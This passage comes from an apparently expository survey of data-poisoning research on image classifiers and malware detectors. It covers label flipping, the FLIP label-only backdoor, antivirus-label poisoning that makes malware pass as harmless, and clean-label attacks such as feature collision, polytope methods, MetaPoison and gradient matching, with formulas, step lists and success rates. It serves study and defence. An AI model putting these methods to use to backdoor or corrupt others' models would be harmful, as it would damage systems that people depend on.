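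More generally, suppose there are $K$ classes and each label has a probability $p$ of being wrong, with all wrong classes equally likely. The correct label stays ahead as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With two classes the limit is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain neural networks can approach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below this limit, given enough data.

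An attacker may need to change many labels to do much damage. A network usually learns from small batches of examples, updating its weights using the average of their gradients. When the gradients from wrong labels cancel out, the correct labels determine the direction of the update. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective batch size, and found that noisier labels required larger datasets. Their result also held for some uneven noise, in which the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes.

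Priebe and colleagues' theorem assumes symmetric label errors, which are spread evenly across the wrong classes, but an attacker can concentrate errors on one class. With ten classes of equal size, evenly spread errors have to reach 90% before any wrong label is as common as the correct one. If the attacker instead relabels dogs as parrots, "parrot" becomes the most common label on dog photographs once just over half of the dogs are mislabelled, which is about 5% of the dataset. The model may still work well on the other nine classes.

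Random label errors harm simpler models more. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote on the answer). Each model trained on 8,000 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. The experimenters replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones and tested the models on 2,000 clean images.

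| Data and model | Clean labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
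| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

The linear models lost between 5 and 7 points at the highest rate. The forest never lost more than 0.75 points, or 15 test images, probably because a wrong label disturbs only a small region of each tree, and the other trees can outvote it there. The linear models have a weight for each of 784 pixels and only 8,000 examples, so they can partly fit the wrong labels. An SVM in two dimensions has little capacity to do this.

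The experiment used a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. The linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, which is probably chance. All the flips were random, so the forest's steadiness is not evidence that it would withstand flips chosen by an attacker.

### Flips around one target

An attacker who wants to change a single answer, and can add examples, has an easy method: put copies of the target into the training set with the wrong label. With $k$ copies, the training loss gains the term

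$$k\,\ell(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_{adv})$$

This is $k$ times the loss that a targeted attacker wants to lower. Ordinary training now lowers it too, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the two-level problem.

In a linear model, the effect of the copies is easy to calculate. With labels of $\pm 1$, one training step on a copy of the target changes the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ of any input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta\,c\,y_{adv}\,(x_t \cdot x + 1)$$

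where $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is a positive number for as long as the copy has any loss. Among inputs that are equally long as vectors, the product $x_t \cdot x$ is largest for the target itself, so the copy moves the target's score further than any other. Similar inputs move almost as far. If the training set contains correctly labelled examples close to the target, they pull the boundary back, and the attacker needs more copies.

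A deep network's decision boundary can bend around a single point, unlike a linear one. The flexibility that let Lu and colleagues' CNN absorb so many flipped labels also lets a network learn the wrong answer for a single image. Jha and colleagues say that an attacker can easily change the prediction for a clean image by corrupting labels alone.

An attacker who can only relabel existing examples has to rely on those already near the target. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many labels the attacker must flip. Their example is a loan applicant who wants a model to approve one application. The attacker knows that the victim will use a linear classifier, but not which training procedure or loss function.

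Gupta and colleagues look for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every label and also gives the target the answer the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly for large datasets. They therefore calculate two bounds:

- For the lower bound, they divide the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add up the results.
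- For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the wrong label, one more than the number of training examples, and train a classifier on everything. If this classifier gives the target the wanted answer, they count the original examples that it gets wrong. Flipping the labels of exactly those examples produces a training set that the classifier fits perfectly.

In one case, flipping two labels in a training set of about 1,400 digits could make a classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4. To test whether such flips work in practice, Gupta and colleagues made the changes given by the upper bound, retrained a classifier and checked its prediction for the target. The table shows averages over many targets for seven of their 15 datasets.

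| Dataset | Training examples | Flips (upper bound) | Share of labels | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D and O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essay scores (BERT features) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 13% | 98% |
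| Film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25% | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 32% | 93% |

Attacks usually failed when only a few flips seemed to be needed. The bound guarantees only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training can produce a different one that classifies the target correctly. The two-flip digit therefore shows that such a small attack could work, but not that it would work reliably.

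The high figures are also uncertain and may overstate how many flips an attacker needs. In 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was less than one flip, so the true minimum could be far below the upper bound. An older method, which requires knowledge of the victim's model and loss function, changed an average of 67 film-review labels in the cases where it found a solution. Its flips succeeded 61% of the time. An attacker who knows the victim's training procedure may therefore need to flip only about 1% of the labels where the other method flipped 25%.

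### When antivirus software supplies the labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that an attacker can flip a malware detector's training labels even when antivirus engines assign them. Antivirus engines often recognise malware by short, specific byte patterns, while a machine-learning detector usually combines evidence from much more of the file. A small edit to the file can therefore reverse an antivirus verdict and barely change what the detector measures.

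The attacker chooses a target program and makes edited versions of it that antivirus engines misclassify. The attacker uploads these to a scanning service such as VirusTotal, where a developer later collects files and verdicts to train a malware detector. The developer's training set then contains mislabeled near-copies of the target, much as if the attacker had inserted them directly. The attacker makes the edits to change the labels, but this isn't pure label flipping because the files also change slightly.

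An attacker can train the detector to classify a piece of malware as harmless, or a legitimate program as malicious, without modifying the program itself.

Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows files, half of them malware, and trained eight detectors on 70% of the files. Some detectors read raw bytes, others read instructions or program structure, and two converted each file into an image. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the detectors classified correctly when trained without poisoning. In one version of the experiment, Microsoft Defender supplied the labels. In the other, 13 antivirus engines jointly supplied them, and a file was labeled harmless only if all 13 agreed that it was.

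| Poisons per target | Share of training set, per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.9% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.7% | 98% | 92% |

The success rates are averages over the eight detectors, and at small budgets they varied a lot from one detector to another. With labels from 13 engines and five poisons per target, the attack succeeded against one image-based detector on 85% of the targets and against the other on 23%.

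Yang and colleagues attacked all 60 targets at once, so the detectors behind the 92% figure had trained on data that was 3.7% poison, not just the 0.06% per target that they emphasise. Their separate tests with one target at a time are better support for the small budget. In those tests, five poisoned samples made four of the eight detectors accept the WannaCry ransomware, and 100 made all eight accept it.

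The detectors performed almost as well on other files. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% with clean training data and at least 97.28% in every poisoned setting.

On the real VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines, the edits clearly worked only for making harmless programs look malicious. Thirty harmless programs had no detections before the edits and an average of 25.9 afterwards. Developers commonly treat about ten detections as proof of malware, so these files would enter a training set with the wrong label. Edits to 30 malicious programs lowered their average from 52.4 detections to 29.4, which is still enough to count as malware. Yang and colleagues assumed that the developer would collect the uploaded files and keep many near-duplicates. A developer who removed duplicates or checked where files came from would train on fewer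 poisoned files.

### A backdoor made only of labels

Jha and colleagues designed a backdoor attack called FLIP that changes only the training labels. The model learns to respond to the trigger even though every training image stays clean and the trigger never appears in the training set. This is surprising because a model would seem to need altered inputs to learn what the trigger looks like.

Changing labels alone can plant a backdoor because training examples affect a network only through the changes they cause in its parameters. If clean photographs with carefully chosen labels cause nearly the same changes as photographs with a trigger, the network ends up with nearly the same backdoor. Like the model-targeted attacks on accuracy, FLIP starts from a model that has the flaw the attacker wants, but it aims to reproduce how that model's parameters changed during training as well as their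 final values.

To make a network classify trucks with a trigger as deer, the attacker first trains private models on ordinary backdoored data, in which trucks carry the trigger and the label "deer", and saves their parameters throughout training. The next stage uses only clean photographs. From a saved state $\theta_k$, the attacker takes one training step on a backdoored batch, which leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. They then take another step from the same state on the clean versions of the images, with adjustable labels, which leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to bring the two results together, by minimising

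$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two results. Dividing by the squared length of the backdoored step stops the large steps early in training from dominating.

At this point each label is a set of scores for all ten classes, and the attacker has to turn it into a single class. For each image, they subtract the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes. They flip only the labels of the images with the largest differences, up to the budget.

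Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that adds a faint wave pattern to the image. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%) made the network give the attacker's answer for 99.4% of test images with the trigger, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. A simpler attack, relabelling the images that already resembled the trigger most, worked less well.

Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the attack in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 99.7% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on clean labels. Most of the flips were on trucks, but 203 were on other classes, and 291 of the new labels weren't "deer". FLIP doesn't require flips to change "truck" to "deer", but most do because those flips best imitate the backdoored training.

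The attack also worked on three other pairs of classes, with success rates between 94% and 99%. With a different trigger, a small patch in one corner, it succeeded only 32% of the time. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

FLIP takes more preparation than ordinary mislabelling. Jha and colleagues trained 50 private models for each attack in their main experiments. In the basic method, the attacker has the training images and knows the victim's type of network. They report that the attack still works when the attacker knows less.

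Labels can also come from another model, as in *knowledge distillation*, where a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". A conventional backdoor doesn't transfer to the student when the student is trained only on clean images. In Jha and colleagues' test, a teacher that responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time produced a student that did so 0.2% of the time. A modified attack, softFLIP, does transfer the backdoor. The teacher's outputs can be probabilities instead of single classes, which gives the attacker finer control than a crowd worker has.

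In Dey and Islam's reproduction, the poisoned network classified 89.5% of ordinary test images correctly, about three points fewer than the clean one. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop, but someone with only the poisoned labels would have no clean model for comparison. The share of mislabelled data is also a poor guide to the danger. Randomly flipping 20% of labels lowered the random forest's accuracy by less than a point and gave the attacker no control over its predictions, while FLIP changed only 3% of labels and let the attacker control how almost every truck image carrying the trigger was classified.

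## How can correctly labelled examples change the answer for one chosen input?

An attacker who can only post photographs online may want a network to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a parrot. They can't add copies of it labelled "parrot" to the training set, because whoever builds the dataset will label them "dog". They need a clean-label attack, in which they slightly alter photographs of parrots so that training on them, correctly labelled, also changes the network's answer for the dog.

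### Measuring the influence of one training image

An early method came from research on explaining predictions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the change in the parameters as

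$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i),y_i), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_j),y_j)$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the extra weight on example $i$ and $n$ is the size of the training set. The reasoning is the same as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines. Multiplying this change in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the effect on that input.

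A researcher can use the result to find the training examples behind a puzzling prediction. An attacker can calculate how changing each pixel of a training image would change that image's effect on the target, and alter the pixels accordingly.

Koh and Liang attacked a network that distinguished dogs from fish and in which the victim retrained only the last layer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack changed the answer for 57% of its targets. Koh and Liang point out that influence functions give accurate estimates only when the model doesn't change too much, but an attacker has to change the model enough to reverse one of its answers.

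### Feature collision

The earlier layers of a deep network convert an image's pixels into a list of numbers, the *feature vector* $\phi(x)$. The last layer separates the classes with straight boundaries in the space of these vectors, called *feature space*. Images of the same class normally lie close together in feature space, but a slight change to an image can sometimes move its feature vector a long way.

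Shafahi and colleagues exploit this to create a *feature collision*. They take a *base image* $x_b$ from the class they want as the wrong answer, such as a parrot, and search for the poison

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target $x_t$ in feature space. Making it small gives the parrot photograph almost the same feature vector as the dog. The second term is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels, and it keeps the photograph looking like a parrot, so that an annotator labels it as one. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms; the photograph becomes visibly distorted if $\beta$ is too low, and the poison's feature vector stays among those of other parrots if it is too high.

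The search starts from the base image and alternates between two steps, with $\lambda$ as the step size:

$$\hat{x} = x - \lambda\,\nabla_x\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2, \qquad x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x}+\lambda\beta\,x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The first step changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second mixes some of the base image back in. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, for example, each new pixel is 80% altered image and 20% base image. The attacker has to know the network to calculate the gradient, but doesn't need the victim's training data.

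An attacker can often know the network because of *transfer learning*. A developer with little data takes a published network trained on a large dataset, freezes all its layers except the last, and trains a new last layer for their own task. The last layer receives only feature vectors, so a poison with the dog's features and the label "parrot" affects it almost exactly as a mislabelled copy of the dog would.

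Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. The training set contained 900 images of each class and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The poisoned models misclassified the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the whole test set was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points at worst. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 levels out of 255, as Koh and Liang had done.

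Training on the poison rotated the last layer's boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. This large rotation did little damage to other answers. The feature space had 2,048 dimensions, so the boundary could turn a long way in directions along which ordinary images hardly differ.

The small training set also helped the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. Each example sets one equation for the weights to satisfy, and when there are more weights than equations, some set of weights normally satisfies them all, as long as no image appears twice. Training was therefore bound to classify the poison according to its label, and the target had nearly the same features, so its classification changed too. With many more examples than weights, the last layer might have misclassified the poison and still classified the target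 correctly. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success in transfer learning.

### When every layer can change

A developer can also *fine-tune* a network, which means continuing to train all its layers on new data. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, with a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. Before fine-tuning, the poison overlapped with the target in feature space, as intended. Fine-tuning hardly moved the last layer's boundary, but it moved the poison back among the frogs and left the target among the airplanes.

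The collision depends on a flaw in the earlier layers, which give two very different pictures the same features. When those layers can change, training on the poison with its correct label corrects the flaw. Developers do this deliberately in *adversarial training*, where they train a network on misleading images with correct labels to make it more robust.

To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before searching for a collision:

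$$x_b \leftarrow \gamma\,x_t + (1-\gamma)\,x_b, \qquad \gamma = 0.3$$

This *watermark* gives the poison and the target some visible features in common, so the earlier layers can't separate them as easily. The attack also needed many poisons made from different base images. When Shafahi and colleagues made all the poisons from one frog, the network learned to tell that frog from the airplane, and the attack failed. It also failed when they used watermarks without the collision search.

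Using 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a chosen target bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. Fine-tuning again left the last layer's boundary almost unchanged, but it moved the target across that boundary along with the poisons.

Targets seemed easier to attack when the network was less confident about them. Shafahi and colleagues found that fifty poisoned frog images changed the answer for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, and for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. They tried only 30 random airplanes, so the difference could be chance.

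The attack has other weaknesses. The network classified only 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, which is poor for CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues admit that their poisoned frogs don't always look clean, though they argue that an annotator who doesn't know the target might not recognise it in the picture.

### Surrounding the target

A feature collision is specific to one network's feature space, so a poison that collides with the target in the attacker's surrogate model may not do so in the victim's model. The attacker could look for a poison that collides with the target in several surrogates at once, but this requires hundreds or thousands of feature values to match in each network. The search then tends to make parts of the target visible in the poison image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows photographs of hooks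 in which a fish's tail, or almost a whole fish, has become visible.

The *convex polytope* attack places several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. Suppose a feature space had only two dimensions, with one poison at (0, 4), another at (4, 0) and the target at (2, 2). Neither poison is close to the target, but any straight boundary that leaves both poisons on the same side also leaves the whole line segment between them on that side, including the target.

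The same holds for any number of poisons and dimensions. If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with no negative weights, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label gives the target that label too. The attacker uses $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}=1$$

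while keeping every pixel close to its original value. The numerator is the squared distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons in surrogate $i$. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target can lie in a different part of the surrounded region in each. The denominator prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the total.

Zhu and colleagues also apply *dropout* to the surrogates. This switches off a random selection of neurons at each step of the search, so one surrogate can serve as many slightly different ones.

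In their main test, Zhu and colleagues trained victim networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained a new last layer for each on 500 further images, including five poisoned ships. The attack aimed to make the network classify a chosen frog as a ship, and they tried it with 50 frogs. They made the poisons with 18 surrogate networks of six designs and tested them on new networks of those designs and two others. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time against any victim, while the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of them.

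Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that this method often leaves the target near the edge of the polytope, because the quantity to minimise reaches zero as soon as the target is inside. A small difference in the victim's feature space can then put the target outside. Their attack fixes every weight at $1/k$, which makes the target the average of the poisons and keeps it near the centre. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation, which cut the average time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47.

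The version that averaged three random dropout patterns at each step succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the convex polytope attack when the victim trained only the last layer, and about 27 points more often when the victim fine-tuned every layer. In the fine-tuning tests, both attacks had to surround the target at several depths of the network, because poisons that surrounded it only in the last layer's features succeeded less than 5% of the time.

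An attacker who wants a camera system to misclassify a particular car doesn't know which photograph the camera will take, so Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's feature vector with the average of the vectors from five photographs of the car at different angles. Five poisons changed the answer for about half of the views the attacker hadn't used, 16 percentage points more than poisons made from one photograph.

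In most of these tests, the attacker can train surrogates on the same images used to train the victim's original network. When the two sets of images did not overlap, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

### Copying the effect of a wrong label

All these attacks need a trained network to start from. If the victim trains a network *from scratch*, its parameters start out random, so the attacker has no settled feature space to aim at. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reports that feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch at any budget tested.

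They returned to the two-level problem, with the target's loss under the wrong label as the objective. Back-gradient optimisation traced the effect of the poisons through 60 to 200 training updates. MetaPoison traces it through only two, starting from parameters $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{tr}(\theta_0,X_p), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{tr}(\theta_1,X_p)$$

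$$X_p \leftarrow X_p-\mu\,\nabla_{X_p}\,\ell(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),y_{adv})$$

Here $X_p$ is the set of poisons, $L_{tr}$ is the training loss on clean data and poisons together, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ are step sizes. The attacker trains for two steps, checks the target's loss under the wrong label, and alters the poisons to lower that loss. Two steps are usually too few to change the answer, but the victim will train for thousands, and the poisons repeatedly push the parameters slightly in the same direction.

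Poisons designed for one network at one stage of training tend to work only on that network at that stage. The attacker therefore averages over 24 networks at different stages, and restarts each from new random parameters when it reaches the last stage. In tests by Huang and colleagues, poisons designed on a single network didn't work. Using 24 networks gave a success rate of 51% without restarts and 60% with them.

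With a budget of 1%, or 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time without a watermark, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. Poisons designed on the ResNet20 network also worked more than 70% of the time on two other types of network. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without revealing how. With a budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of cases, though they trained only 20 models at each budget.

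During training from scratch, the target's features gradually move towards the poisons' class. The poisons don't collide with the target in feature space, so a defender can't find them by looking for dog images whose features lie among those of the birds.

The attacker can also use poisons from the target's own class, which feature collision doesn't allow. For example, someone might upload altered photographs of themselves so that a face recognition system later fails to identify them. In tests by Huang and colleagues with a 10% poison budget, altered bird images made networks misclassify a chosen bird in every run, and altered airplane images made them misclassify a chosen airplane in 95% of runs.

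MetaPoison was much weaker as an availability attack, raising the overall error rate by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that trying to change the answers for many images at once puts too many constraints on the poisons.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, developed a cheaper method, *gradient matching*. It relies on the same principle as the backdoor attack FLIP, but adjusts pixels instead of labels, so that correctly labelled images have nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled copy of the target. The attacker looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ to the poisons that minimise

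$$1-\cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_t),y_{adv}),\;\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of the gradients varies greatly during training.

The attack works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
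2. Choose some training images from the class wanted as the wrong answer, and make small random changes to their pixels.
3. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim's training program may do.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring the gradients closer in direction, without exceeding the limit on each pixel.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Restart from different random changes, and keep the set of poisons with the best match.

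If the gradient of the loss on the victim's whole training set stays less than 90 degrees from the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label, small enough training steps lower both losses. But the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of parameters, and the clean images also affect each step, so only an experiment can show whether the match lasts through a complete training run.

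The search takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. Geiping and colleagues count up to 8,893 passes for MetaPoison, though the MetaPoison paper reports that 500 poisons take only about six hours on a graphics processor. Reducing the computation made it possible to attack networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of the training images, by no more than 8 levels out of 255 per pixel, and made a ResNet-34 misclassify the target. They describe this as the first successful attack of its kind on the full ImageNet dataset.

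### Testing attacks under the same conditions

The success rates above come from different networks, datasets and limits on the poisons, so they don't show which attack is best. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt the original experiments as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. They averaged each result over 100 attempts with randomly chosen targets and base images.

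In the original conditions, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. These networks had trained with an algorithm called Adam and without *data augmentation*, which randomly flips and crops each image. Image classifiers more often train with stochastic gradient descent and augmentation. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to this kind of training, feature collision fell to 51% and the convex polytope attack to 19%. Augmentation probably causes some of this drop by shifting pixels that the attacker had adjusted for one exact position.

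Some of the poisons were also visibly distorted. Feature collision made a cat image unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack covered an airplane in heavy noise. The original feature collision experiments set no firm limit on how far a pixel could change, while the convex polytope experiments allowed about 25 levels out of 255. With a limit of 8 levels, every attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested became less effective. The distortion may help explain why feature collision reached 92% here but only about 60% in Shafahi and colleagues' own fine-tuning tests.

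Aghakhani and colleagues also report benchmark results for training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of attempts, and every other attack in under 3%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, their own attack, bullseye polytope, ranked first at 44%, and gradient matching ranked second at 32%. This is surprising because they designed bullseye polytope for transfer learning. An attack's rank on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

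### Easy and hard targets

Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison's success depended more on the choice of target image than on the choice of classes. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later studied these differences between targets using gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

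The attacks were meant to make a network trained from scratch give each of the nine wrong answers for 100 airplanes. Each attack was tested in eight training runs with a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied between attacks: 59% succeeded in all eight runs, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

This average is three times the benchmark's 26% for the same attack on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim's network and training, and they mention that attacks designed on surrogates lose much of their effect. The difference in assumptions probably explains some of the gap, but the tests may also differ in other ways.

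To predict which targets are easy to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each. They calculated the share of all 4,000 predictions for an image that were correct, which they call *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). An image that networks get right early and keep getting right has a high EPA. If the prediction keeps changing, the image probably lies near a boundary between classes, where a small change can switch its predicted class.

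For one image of a car that the networks almost always classified correctly, with an EPA of 0.999, 78% of attacks failed. For another, with an EPA of 0.68, only 10% failed. The table compares the images with the highest and lowest EPA in several settings. The budget was 1% unless the table gives another figure.

| Setting | Attack | Success, highest EPA | Success, lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 from scratch, airplanes | Gradient matching | 47% | 94% |
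| CIFAR-10 from scratch, dogs | Gradient matching | 96% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 from scratch, dogs, 0.1% budget | Gradient matching | 26% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, a different network (VGG-13), wrong answer "bird" | Gradient matching | 22% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained | Feature collision | 1% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained | Bullseye polytope | 50% | 95% |
| TinyImageNet, one pair of classes, 0.05% budget | Gradient matching | 66% | 25% |
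| TinyImageNet, another pair of classes, 0.05% budget | Gradient matching | 78% | 53% |

On CIFAR-10, images with a high EPA were harder to poison in every setting, although the dog images were so vulnerable at a 1% budget that the difference almost disappeared. On TinyImageNet, however, gradient matching worked better on the high-EPA images. Xu and colleagues think that, with only 500 examples per class, the networks hadn't learned the dataset well enough for their predictions during training to mean much.

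Some attacks on low-EPA images succeed trivially, because a clean network already gives the answer the attacker wants. This can't explain most of the gap for airplanes. Even if a quarter of the attacks on low-EPA airplanes were trivial, the rest would still have succeeded about 92% of the time.

Comparing extremes makes EPA look more useful than it is for an ordinary target. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51, so EPA accounted for about 26%.

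Xu and colleagues found that EPA separated easier targets from harder ones when a trained network's final confidence did not. They compared two groups of airplane images that networks classified correctly with over 99% confidence on average. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher EPA and 91% of the time on the other, even though the networks' final confidence was slightly higher for the second group. Shafahi and colleagues' method of choosing low-confidence targets may still work, because this test didn't include images that the networks were unsure about.

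EPA also gives an image the same score whatever wrong answer the attacker wants. To compare the wrong answers for one target, Xu and colleagues calculate a *poisoning distance*: the smallest single step along the target's gradient that makes a clean network give the wrong answer $y_{adv}$:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta>0 : f_{\theta^*-\eta g}(x_t)=y_{adv}\}, \qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_t),y_{adv})$$

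They also estimate a minimum budget, using Lu and colleagues' theory of which parameters an attacker can reach by poisoning. For ships, the wrong answer that was hardest to produce had an average distance of 0.119 and an attack success rate of 67%, while the easiest had a distance of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%. Each measure correctly ranked the hardest wrong answer as harder than the easiest for eight of the ten classes. Neither measure requires the defender to run an attack.

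Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because the average overstates how well an attack works on them. This is the right test for an attacker who needs one particular piece of luggage to pass a scanner. But an attacker who would accept any of a thousand targets can pick an easy one, so even the average understates the risk to the defender.

A larger budget may not make up for a difficult target. Gradient matching was tested on the ten CIFAR-10 images with the lowest EPA, which are easy targets, and the ten with the highest, which are hard ones. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easy images with a budget of 0.1%, and 73% of the time on the hard images with a budget of 5%.

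## Can small changes to correctly labelled data make it useless for training?

MetaPoison's correctly labelled images could change a network's answer for one target, but hardly raised its overall error rate. Someone who can slightly alter every image in a dataset can raise that rate far more without changing any labels.

The person with that much control is usually the data's owner. For example, an artist who wants to show pictures online but stop companies from training models on them might add faint noise to each picture before publishing it. The pictures look the same to people, but a model trained on them does badly on ordinary pictures. Here the poisoner is protecting the data, and the "victim" is a trainer who took it without permission. Papers differ on which of the two they call the attacker. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) use the term for the trainer in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*,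 while Yu and Sakuma (2025) use it for the owner in *Beyond Full Poisoning*.

The owner faces the same two-level problem as the availability attacker, but adds noise $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ instead of adding poisons. The noise may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ ($\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$), usually 8 levels out of 255. Unlike an attacker who can inject poisons with any content, the owner can't add images or change them visibly. The owner also doesn't know which network the trainer will use, so most methods rely on a surrogate network.

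### Noise that lowers the error

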